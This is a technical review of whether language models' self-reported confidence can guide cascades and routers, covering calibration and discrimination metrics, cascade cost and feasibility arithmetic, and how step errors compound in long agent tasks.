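# Can a language model's self-reported confidence be trusted to route queries, agent tasks and long reasoning?

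## What a model's self-reported confidence is and how a router uses it

Self-reported confidence is a language model's estimate, given in its output, of how likely its answer is to be right. It can be a number such as 80%, a yes or no, or a special symbol after the answer. Routing is choosing which model or person handles a query. Large models cost more and respond more slowly than small ones, and many queries do not need them. Companies that run several models can use confidence estimates to help decide which queries to send to a large one.

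Suppose a help desk uses two models, a small, cheap one and a large, expensive one. A customer asks whether the warranty on a phone bought abroad covers water damage. The small model answers that it does and gives its confidence as 0.62. This is below the operator's threshold of 0.70, so the software discards the answer and sends the question to the large model, whose reply is the only one the customer sees. If the confidence had been 0.81, the software would have sent the customer the small model's answer without running the large model.

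This arrangement is called a cascade, and passing the query up is called escalation. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) distinguishes cascades, in which the cheap model always goes first, from other routers, which pick a model before any answer exists. The last stage of a cascade can be a person instead of a model. The operator pays for both models on every escalated query, so a cascade that escalates the wrong queries wastes money and still lets errors through. Its value therefore depends heavily on whether the 0.62 carries any information.

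### Three forms of self-report

A model's stated confidence is the estimate it gives when asked, whether as a number or a phrase. The simplest way to get one is to ask for a number. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, had small models grade students' conversations about mathematics and added one field to the grading prompt: "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?", on a scale from 0 to 100. The field came last, so the model had already given its grade when it produced the number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried several other prompts. Some asked for the number in a second message, some asked for up to four candidate answers with a probability for each, and others let the model answer with a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted to a number using a survey of 123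 people.

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it produces a stated confidence such as "62" in the same way. Any model that produces text can therefore state a confidence, but that number can be plausible and wrong, just as an answer can.

A second form of self-reported confidence comes from a yes-or-no question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)". They call this probability P(True). A model computes a probability for every possible next token before writing one, so the software can use a graded score instead of just the written reply "(A)".

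The third form is the confidence token. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, add two new tokens to a model's vocabulary, one meaning confident and one meaning unconfident, and train the model on its own right and wrong answers to put the appropriate one after each answer. The score is the confident token's share of the probability on the two:

c = P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident))

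With probabilities of 0.31 and 0.19, c is 0.62. The query goes to the larger model whenever c is below the threshold.

### Signals that do not ask the model

A router can also estimate confidence without asking the model. The option that takes the least compute is a token-probability signal, which combines the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, for instance by averaging them. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) both object that these probabilities reflect wording as well as substance. A model may put nearly all its probability on Paris as the capital of France but split it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so that no single string scores high. P(True) avoids this problem because the possible replies are fixed. Token probabilities are also not always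 available. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's programming interface does not expose them and that OpenAI disables them for its reasoning models.

Measuring agreement among repeated samples needs no such access. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) has a model work through the same question several times, with some randomness, and takes the most common final answer. That answer's share of the votes can serve as its confidence, so 7 votes out of 10 gives 0.7. For free text, where samples rarely match word for word, *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups the samples by meaning, adds up the probability p(c) of each group c, and computes the entropy −Σ p(c) log p(c). The entropy is 0 if every sample means the same thing and 0.69 if the probability splits evenly between two meanings. Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one, which works against a router's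 purpose of saving money.

The remaining option is to have a separate model judge the answer. In *FrugalGPT*, an early cascade of commercial language models, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) trained a small model to read a query and an answer and return a reliability score between 0 and 1. In their example, which used news headlines about the price of gold, the software kept GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L and kept that answer if it scored above 0.37. All other queries went to GPT-4. A threshold is specific to one model and one workload, as the gap between 0.96 and 0.37 illustrates. The judge is too, because it learns from examples with known answers. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes later designs that used the other signals. AutoMix has a model verify answers after seeing a few examples, and Agreement-Based Cascading escalates a query depending on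 how much several responses agree.

The advantage of self-report over these alternatives is that a stated number takes only a few extra tokens, works through any interface and requires no second model. Whether the number is good is a separate question, and "good" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. Model A's reported confidence varies from question to question, while Model B reports 0.70 every time.

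| Answer | Right? | A's confidence | B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | yes | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | yes | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 4 | yes | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | yes | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 6 | yes | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 7 | no | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 8 | yes | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 9 | no | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 10 | no | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Formally, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. Model A does not meet this condition. It is underconfident at 0.90, where all four answers are right, and overconfident at 0.80, where two of three are right, and at 0.60, where one of three is right.

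Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns those gaps into one number. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers:

ECE(A) = 0.4 × |1.00 − 0.90| + 0.3 × |0.67 − 0.80| + 0.3 × |0.33 − 0.60| = 0.16

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. With all ten answers in a single bin, A's average confidence is 0.78 and its accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE drops to 0.08 although the model hasn't changed. Papers also compute ECE differently. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Tian and colleagues describe averaging squared gaps. ECEs from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

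The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It needs no bins, and lower is better. A right answer at 0.90 contributes 0.01, and the wrong answer at 0.80 contributes 0.64. Over the ten answers, A scores 0.164 and B scores 0.210.

The other property, discrimination, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. In A's column, the right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, four pairs are ties, and the wrong answer has higher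 confidence in one, so the AUROC is (16 + 2)/21, or 0.86. In B's column, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

In a cascade with a threshold of 0.70, the software accepts model A's answers 1 to 7, six of which are right, and escalates the other three, two of which are wrong. Model B is right 70% of the time and always reports 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But its confidence is useless for routing, because a threshold of 0.70 accepts all ten answers and any higher threshold escalates all ten. An operator with the budget to escalate three of B's answers would have to choose them at random, and would catch 0.9 of the three errors on average, compared with two for A.

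A predictor that always reports its own average accuracy is calibrated whatever the task (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*). The Brier score differs between A and B because it reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. A standard decomposition splits the score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for that separation, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. The sum is 0.031 − 0.077 + 0.210 for A and 0 − 0 + 0.210 for B.

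The opposite failure, good ranking with poor calibration, is much less serious for a router. Halving all of A's confidences, to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30, raises the ECE to 0.31 but doesn't change their order. The AUROC is therefore still 0.86, and a threshold of 0.35 escalates the same three answers as before. An operator with enough graded queries can find that threshold by trial, or refit the scale with a correction such as those Guo and colleagues compare. Those corrections assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the graded ones. Without enough graded queries, an operator needs calibrated confidences to know in advance what a threshold of 0.70 means.

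*Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) points out that a cascade's accuracy at a given threshold depends partly on whether the next model answers the escalated queries correctly, so even a good AUROC does not determine how well the cascade will do.

### From short answers to long work

Routing on confidence is older than today's language models. Burleigh recalls that in educational testing, the Intelligent Essay Assessor sent essays it had scored with low confidence to human raters. In 2022, researchers added the option of asking a model to state its confidence in words.

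Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after answering arithmetic questions, with its actual accuracy on each type of question as the target. This target was crude, since even 10 × 10 = 100 could be assigned low confidence because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications, but the training partly worked. After training only on addition and subtraction, the model was tested on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. Its Brier score there was 0.220, better than 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess at 0.153 and worse than token probabilities at 0.104.

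In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) was poorly calibrated with no examples in the prompt and reasonably calibrated with twenty. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question clearly helped on short-answer questions, but helped less on code and mathematical word problems, which need longer answers. The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. A model trained this way on trivia alone had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia and 0.624 on the word problems.

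A year later Tian and colleagues found that chat models could give a usable confidence score without special training. Developers had tuned these models on human ratings, which tends to worsen the calibration of token probabilities. On trivia questions, asking gpt-3.5-turbo for its confidence gave an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for agreement among ten samples. On questions built around popular misconceptions the figures were 0.389 and 0.451, so the stated confidence was still better calibrated than agreement, but poorly calibrated overall.

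Most of this early evidence concerns single questions with short, checkable answers. The work people now want to route is often longer, partly because it includes a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In an example from *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), Jane has four apples and eats half, and the question is how many are left. The trace begins by working out that she ate two. On hard problems a trace can run for pages.

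An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and receives the results. Its trajectory is the full sequence of steps and observations on one task. Lin, Lan and colleagues write this as (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting state and each action a is followed by an observation o.

Suppose an agent fixing a bug edits the wrong file at step 3, and the tests fail forty steps later. A confidence of 0.62 at step 3 might be the probability that the edit is correct or that the whole repair will succeed, and these events have different probabilities. The router also has to choose when to ask for the model's confidence. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that one score at the end is not enough, because an early mistake can derail everything after it. But at the start, the model has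 little information to base a forecast on. If long runs tend to fail, the step count alone predicts failure, so a forecast can look better than it is. Any self-report should therefore beat the step-index baseline, which forecasts success using only the number of steps the agent has taken.

Methods developed for short answers assume one input, one output, a correctness label for that output, and test questions much like the ones used for tuning. Long agent tasks can violate all four assumptions at once. The question is whether, after pages of reasoning or dozens of steps, a confidence score like 0.62 still separates work that will succeed from work that will fail, even when the threshold was set on a different workload.

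## Theory of when a confidence threshold saves money without losing accuracy

A cascade is worth building only if it costs less than sending every query to the large model and gives answers that are about as good. This depends on how well the small model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and on the price and accuracy of both models. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (Ahuja, 2026) combines these quantities in a short calculation that an operator can do before tuning a threshold.

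### The cost and error of a cascade

Let q be the small model's accuracy and u the large model's error rate. At a given threshold, the software escalates a share s of the small model's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. A perfect signal would have s = 1 and f = 0, and an uninformative one has s = f. Raising the threshold increases both, and AUROC is the area under the curve that s traces against f along the way. The escalation rate is

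e = s(1 − q) + fq

The last input is k, the cost of a small-model answer divided by the cost of a large-model answer. If a large-model answer costs 1, the cascade costs k + e per query, because every query goes to the small model first and a share e is then escalated to the large one. Always using the large model costs 1 per query, so the cascade is cheaper when e < 1 − k.

There are four cases for the error rate. The example values use q = 0.70, u = 0.10, s = 0.80 and f = 0.20, assuming the large model is equally likely to fail on any query.

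| Small model's answer | Decision | Share of queries | Share in example | Errors in example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | accept | q(1 − f) | 0.56 | 0 |
| right | escalate | qf | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| wrong | accept | (1 − q)(1 − s) | 0.06 | 0.060 |
| wrong | escalate | (1 − q)s | 0.24 | 0.024 |

Adding up the errors gives

error = (1 − q)(1 − s) + ue

which is 0.098 here. The escalation rate is 0.38, so with k = 0.1 the cascade costs 0.48. It costs less than half as much as the large model alone and makes slightly fewer errors, 9.8% against 10%. It can come out ahead because it keeps many of the small model's right answers, including some to questions that the large model would have got wrong.

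With an uninformative signal at the same escalation rate, s and f are both 0.38. The cost is still 0.48, but the error rises to 0.3 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.224. In this example, the informative signal improves accuracy by 12.6 percentage points. Real signals can provide a much smaller gain. Burleigh found that a cascade of Gemini models, whose small model had poorly calibrated confidence, graded worse than the large model alone.

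### Whether any threshold is good enough

Suppose the operator will tolerate an error rate up to δ higher than the large model's. The cascade then has to satisfy

(1 − q)(1 − s) + ue ≤ u + δ

Let e_min be the lowest escalation rate at which it can do so. A better signal catches the same errors with fewer escalations, so it has a lower e_min. The cost requirement is e < 1 − k, and some threshold meets both requirements exactly when

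k < 1 − e_min

This is Ahuja's feasibility condition. It applies when the small model's error rate exceeds the large model's by more than δ, since otherwise the operator could use the small model for everything.

In general e_min depends on the whole curve of s against f. Ahuja solves for it at the two extremes of signal quality:

- With an uninformative signal, e_min = 1 − δ/((1 − q) − u), so a cascade is feasible only if k < δ/((1 − q) − u).
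- With a perfect signal, e_min = ((1 − q) − u − δ)/(1 − u), so a cascade is feasible only if k < 1 − ((1 − q) − u − δ)/(1 − u).

In the example, with δ = 0.01, these limits are 0.05 and 0.79. If a small-model answer costs more than 79% as much as an escalation, no confidence signal can make the cascade worthwhile. If it costs less than 5% as much, even random escalation makes the cascade worthwhile. Between the two limits, the result depends on how good the signal is. At k = 0.1, random escalation would have to send 95% of queries to the large model, for a total cost of 1.05. A perfect signal would send only 21%, for a total cost of 0.31.

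When local computing is free or nearly so, as when the small model runs on a phone or server the operator already owns, k approaches 0 and every signal passes the test. The cascade is then feasible even with random escalation, but signal quality determines nearly all of the saving. Random escalation still sends 95% of queries to the large model and saves 5%, whereas a perfect signal saves 79%. Ahuja acknowledges that owned hardware still uses energy and could be doing other work, so in practice k is small but not zero.

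Anything that makes the small model write more raises k. If the confidence score comes from agreement among N samples, the cost is Nk + e, and the example cascade costs more than the large model when N exceeds six. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested this kind of cascade in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, using two Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They took ten samples per query and used parameter counts to estimate that a large-model answer costs as much as 12 small-model answers. At its most accurate threshold, their cascade cost the equivalent of 16.7 small-model answers per query, 39% more than always using the large model. With five samples, it cost the equivalent of 9.8 to 11.6 small-model answers and was at least as accurate as the large model.

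A stated confidence avoids this expense, but a long reasoning trace can make the small model expensive again. Suppose the small model costs a tenth as much per token as the large one but writes five times as many tokens. Then k is 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the example cascade costs 0.88 instead of 0.48. A threshold that saves half the bill when the reasoning is short could save very little when it is long, even if the confidence scores are just as good.

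### When both models fail on the same queries

The error of 0.098 relied on the large model failing equally often on every query. In reality, questions that are hard for a small model tend to be hard for a large one too. Suppose the large model fails on 25% of the queries the small model got wrong and on 3.6% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 10%. The cascade's error is now

0.06 + 0.24 × 0.25 + 0.14 × 0.036 = 0.125

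The small model's confidence is as informative as before and the cost is still 0.48, but the cascade has gone from slightly better than the large model to clearly worse, and its error is above the target of 0.11. A higher threshold might escalate 90% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones. That would lower the error to 0.106 and raise the cost to 0.61, so the cascade would still be worthwhile but would save 39% rather than 52%.

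Ahuja recognises this problem and argues that it makes the feasibility condition optimistic, because harder escalated queries raise e_min. The proof uses an uninformative signal, which is an odd choice, since random escalation picks queries of average difficulty. In the example, the error under random escalation stays at 0.224. The conclusion does hold for an informative signal, because at any threshold, more large-model failures among the escalated queries mean more errors overall.

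Pishehvar and colleagues tested a small and a large model on 250 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and found that their errors overlapped heavily. The small model was right on 37.2% of the problems and the large model on 48.4%, and both were wrong on 42.8%. The large model therefore failed on 68% of the problems the small model got wrong, compared with 24% of those the small model got right, so escalation could not fix most of the small model's errors.

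They also tested how well disagreement among the small model's samples predicted two events. The AUROC was 0.871 for the small model being wrong, and 0.734 for the small model being wrong and the large one right. On a separate set of 150 problems, the figures were 0.863 and 0.648. An operator who looked only at the first AUROC would overestimate how well disagreement identifies queries worth escalating.

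Part of the reason is that escalation often helps most on queries of medium difficulty, since both models answer the easy ones correctly and both fail on the hardest ones. But a confidence threshold escalates the hardest queries first, because the small model's confidence tends to be lowest on them.

The quantity that a router should estimate is the gain from escalating. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best possible rule for a two-model cascade escalates a query when

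P(large model right) − P(small model right) > c

where c is the cost of an escalation, expressed in units of accuracy. Suppose the small model has a 30% chance of answering one query correctly and the large model 35%, while for another query the chances are 60% and 95%. Escalating gains 5 percentage points on the first query and 35 on the second. If c is 0.10, only the second is worth escalating. A threshold of 0.50 on the small model's confidence does the reverse, and a threshold of 0.70 escalates both. No threshold on that confidence escalates the second query alone, even though the confidences are perfectly calibrated.

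Confidence alone is enough when the large model always improves accuracy more on queries the small model is less likely to get right, because ranking queries from least to most confident then also ranks them from largest to smallest gain. This happens, for instance, if the large model is equally accurate on every query. Jitkrittum and colleagues, who studied classifiers rather than chatbots, identify three situations where confidence alone can fail: the large model is a specialist that does well on only some queries, some of the labels are wrong, or the queries differ from those the models were trained on.

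Dylan Bouchard's *Is Escalation Worth It?*, in a version revised after its release in May 2026, has a formula for how much the overlap matters. Let A_S be the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own correctness, and A_L the AUROC of the same confidence scores for the large model's correctness. Averaged over all escalation rates from 0 to 1, the accuracy gained over random escalation is

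q(1 − q)(A_S − 0.5) − u(1 − u)(A_L − 0.5)

With q = 0.70, u = 0.10 and A_S = 0.80, the gain is 6.3 percentage points if the small model's confidence carries no information about the large model (A_L = 0.50), and 4.5 points if A_L is 0.70. The subtracted term is small when the large model is almost always right, and its weight is greatest when the large model is right half the time. Confidence thresholds are therefore riskiest on work that is difficult for both models, which probably includes many long agent tasks.

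Bouchard tested this with artificial confidence scores whose AUROC for the first model's own correctness was always 0.90. Some scores reflected only that model's correctness, while others also reflected how many of the other models failed on the query. As the weight on this shared difficulty increased to its maximum, the average gain over random escalation fell from 3.9 percentage points to −1.1 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and from 4.5 to 1.4 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. A confidence score can therefore be very good at identifying a model's own mistakes and still do worse than random escalation.

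A self-report covers only one of the two probabilities in the optimal rule. An operator could train a separate predictor of the gain on queries that both models have answered, but this is difficult. Bouchard trained one score to predict whether the cheaper model was correct and another to predict the gain, both from the cheaper model's token probabilities. On four of five benchmarks, the two scores were almost equally good at identifying queries that escalation would fix, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.79. On the fifth, a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, training on the gain raised the AUROC from 0.45 to 0.53, which is still close to chance.

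### Routing before the small model answers

With a cascade, the user pays for the small model's answer even when the software discards it. A router that picks a model from the question alone avoids that cost but has less information. The original version of *Is Escalation Worth It?* compared the two approaches using eight models from five providers. Bouchard randomly split the benchmark questions 50 times, each time choosing the models and thresholds on one part and testing them on the rest. The cascades used a confidence score computed from token probabilities, so the study did not test self-reported confidence. The router used an embedding of the question, a list of numbers representing its content, to predict which models would answer correctly.

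Choosing the best two-model cascade for the budget cut costs by up to 79.5% compared with always using the most accurate model, if the operator accepted 90% of the best achievable accuracy. But the router did better than the cascades on four of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Router's median accuracy advantage over the cascade (percentage points) | AUROC of cascade's signal | AUROC of router's signal |
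|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | +0.3 | 0.714 | 0.657 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −3.2 | 0.746 | 0.490 |
| MATH (mathematics) | +0.2 | 0.647 | 0.715 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | +1.4 | 0.699 | 0.608 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +1.8 | 0.773 | 0.725 |

On three of the four benchmarks where the router beat the cascade, its signal was worse. Bouchard concludes that the advantage came mainly from cost. In Ahuja's notation, a router that sends a share e of queries straight to the large model costs k(1 − e) + e, which is ke less than a cascade with the same escalation rate. In the example with k = 0.1 and e = 0.38, the router costs 0.44 instead of 0.48. For 0.48, it could send 42% of queries to the large model instead of 38%. The extra escalations can make up for some poor choices, but not for a signal with no information, as the TriviaQA result shows.

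To separate the effect of cost from that of signal quality, Bouchard also ran a cascade that used the router's embedding signal. By median results, the router beat this cascade on every benchmark except TriviaQA, although the paper's text reports an advantage on all five. This supports the cost explanation, but the router may also have benefited from choosing among all the models in its pool for each question, while the cascade used one pair of models at any given budget. The router's advantages on MMLU and MATH are also very small.

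Ahuja argues that the cost explanation applies only where the operator pays for each small-model answer. The arithmetic supports this. As k approaches 0, so does the router's saving of ke, and the approach with the better signal should win. The cascade had the better signal on four of the five benchmarks. The feasibility condition is less relevant to comparing cascades with routers, because it compares a cascade with always using the large model. Ahuja explicitly excludes routers that decide before the small model runs, and reports no experiments.

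Bouchard calculated costs from commercial token prices. The cheapest model cost about 2% as much per question as the most accurate one on SimpleQA and about 16% as much on MMLU. However, the best cascade often started with a model more expensive than the cheapest. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-V3 followed by GPT-4o was the best pair at the most budgets, and DeepSeek-V3's token prices were about a fifth of GPT-4o's. The finding is therefore evidence about operators who buy both models by the token. When the small model runs on a user's own device, a cascade should do better than a router if its confidence signal is better than what the router can learn from the question alone, but neither paper tested that case.

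## Theory of how step errors combine over a long task

The cascade formulas assume that each query gets one answer with one confidence score. An agent may instead report a confidence at every step, and the router has to combine these into an estimate for the whole run, most obviously by multiplying them. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it will get all of 20 steps right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

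Multiplying also magnifies any error in the step confidences. If the same agent reports 99% confidence per step, the product is 0.99²⁰ = 82%. An overstatement of four percentage points per step becomes one of 46 points for the whole run. A router with a threshold of 0.70 would then keep the task with the cheap agent, which fails it almost two times in three.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to work out how long a task an agent can complete. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing without an error falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. It has an even chance of completing about 14 steps without an error at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Over hundreds of steps, the stated confidence in each step would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point for the product of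 those confidences to be a useful estimate of the agent's chance of finishing without an error.

The calculation assumes that step accuracy is constant, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the agent never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and agents can violate all three.

### Why calibrated steps are not enough

Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong probability of completing the task, even when every step confidence is perfectly calibrated. They consider a two-step task in which one toss of a fair coin decides both steps. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is calibrated at each step. The product is 1/4, but the agent completes the task half the time. If instead step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the confidences are still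 calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the agent never completes the task. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those confidences can be right in both.

What differs is the correlation ρ between the outcomes of the two steps. If the steps have success rates p₁ and p₂,

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the coin example this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 when ρ = 1 and 0 when ρ = −1. For two steps that each succeed 95% of the time, correlation matters little, because the probability that both succeed is always between 0.90 and 0.95. For 20 such steps, the probability that all succeed can range from 0, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, to 0.95, if the steps all fail in the same runs.

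Failures can cluster in the same runs even if no error causes another. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, so that every step succeeds, and half are hard, so that each step succeeds 90% of the time. The agent then completes 20 steps without a failure on 56% of tasks. If every step in every task had the average success rate of 95%, it would do so on only 36%.

The chance that every step succeeds always equals the chance that step 1 succeeds, times the chance that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 did, and so on. Lin and colleagues' general result is that multiplying the steps' overall success rates instead is wrong to the extent that steps succeed more or less often after an error-free start than they do overall. If they succeed more often, the product is too low. The same correlation between an error-free start and success at the next step matters more as a run gets longer. It shifts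 the step's success rate from its overall rate four times as much when 36% of runs are still error-free as when 90% are.

An operator could ask the agent for these conditional probabilities, but the agent often lacks reliable information about whether its earlier steps succeeded. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines runs on AgentCE-Bench, where an agent looks up values and enters them in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the grid held a wrong value, although the agent's history contained a message confirming the entry.

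Lin and colleagues' result also assumes that one failed step makes the whole task fail. This isn't true of agents that repeat a failed search or fix code after a failed test, so multiplying the success probabilities of their steps can understate their chances of completing the task. If an agent makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes 20 steps 82% of the time. An operator could make the assumption true by definition by counting a step as successful only if the task can still succeed afterwards, but that would require knowing what the router is meant to estimate.

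### Overconfidence and dependence in two experiments

Multiplying the confidences of the individual steps overestimates the chance that the whole task succeeds if the model is overconfident about the steps, and underestimates it if step errors are positively correlated. Two experiments by Lin and colleagues show how large each effect can be.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, either GSM8K word problems or trivia, and stated its confidence in each answer. It answered each chain either in one conversation or in four separate ones. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. Each condition had 150 chains.

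| Questions | Conversations | Answers right | Chains right | ECE per answer | ECE per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | one | 78% | 42% | 0.175 | 0.420 |
| Word problems | separate | 79% | 38% | 0.184 | 0.528 |
| Trivia | one | 74% | 29% | 0.159 | 0.361 |
| Trivia | separate | 73% | 29% | 0.203 | 0.466 |

The model's stated confidence was between 0.90 and 0.98, far above its accuracy. Multiplying these confidence values gave chains an average predicted success probability of 65% to 91%, depending on the condition, but only 29% to 42% succeeded. The calibration error more than doubled in every condition.

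Nearly all of this error came from overconfidence. For word problems in one conversation, the product of the stated confidences averaged 0.840, the product of the actual success rates was 0.372, and the share of successful chains was 0.420. Overconfidence raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring dependence lowered it by only 0.048. A small regression fitted to chains with known outcomes reduced the chain ECE to between 0.04 and 0.18 without modelling dependence.

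The experiment could not have found much dependence between errors, because no question relied on the answer to another. The correlation between errors was 0.089 for word problems in one conversation and close to zero in the other three conditions. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in ALFWorld, a simulated household where each action changes what the agent can do next. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps per attempt. ALFWorld includes a planner that can compute the remaining route to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it did not make that route longer.

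Dependence between steps mattered much more here. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.490, but the measured chance of 20 correct steps in a row was 0.622. For 50 steps the figures were 0.139 and 0.274, so the product was about half the measured value. The agents' stated confidence in individual steps was also too low, which would push a product of stated confidences down further. With the chained questions, the product of stated confidences was much too high, so an operator can't fix it with one standard correction.

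Part of the dependence in ALFWorld arose because some games were harder than others. Comparing repeated attempts at the same game removes this effect and reduces the correlation between a step's success and an error-free start from 0.079 to 0.035. The remaining correlation depends heavily on what counts as a correct step. It was 0.395 under a stricter definition that required progress towards the goal. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.265 under the strict definition and 0.021 under the lenient one, too small to distinguish from zero.

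The ALFWorld runs also came close to the assumption that one error is fatal. Only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded, compared with 51% and 32% of all runs. Yet the agents could often undo the damage, since the remaining route later returned to its length before the first error in 60% of Qwen's runs and 63% of Llama's. Lin and colleagues blame the low success rates on the steps that the agents spent recovering. Hard games probably also produce more errors, so the errors themselves may explain only part of the difference.

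### How earlier errors affect later steps

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's errors make further errors more likely, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers from −99 to 99 to five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

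The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early slip did not automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

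Larger models were just as vulnerable to self-conditioning, but models that wrote a reasoning trace before answering did not show it. Step accuracy in the affected models therefore depends on earlier errors rather than staying at a constant 95% or 99%. This would produce the kind of positive correlation that Lin and colleagues measured. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models of the same sizes to examine which part of a long task fails. Inserting blocks of text into the context disrupted the models' tracking of a counter, which they updated at every step, far more than their work on the current item.

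Errors in the context can also distort confidence. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice questions after placing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. The models' answer probabilities also became more concentrated after the models saw earlier answers, even incorrect ones. Confidence measured from token probabilities could therefore rise while accuracy falls. The experiment did not ask the models to state their confidence, so it does not show whether self-reports have the same problem.

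*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed, which is a reason to delete errors from the history. But the same paper points out that clearing the context also discards the information about what went wrong.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested this trade-off on 319 AgentCE-Bench runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over from that point, and measured how many of the next two or three unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, ended up correct.

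| What the new model saw | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| The original history and an uninformative note | 51% |
| The original history and a note giving the error and the correct value | 66% |
| A history altered to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

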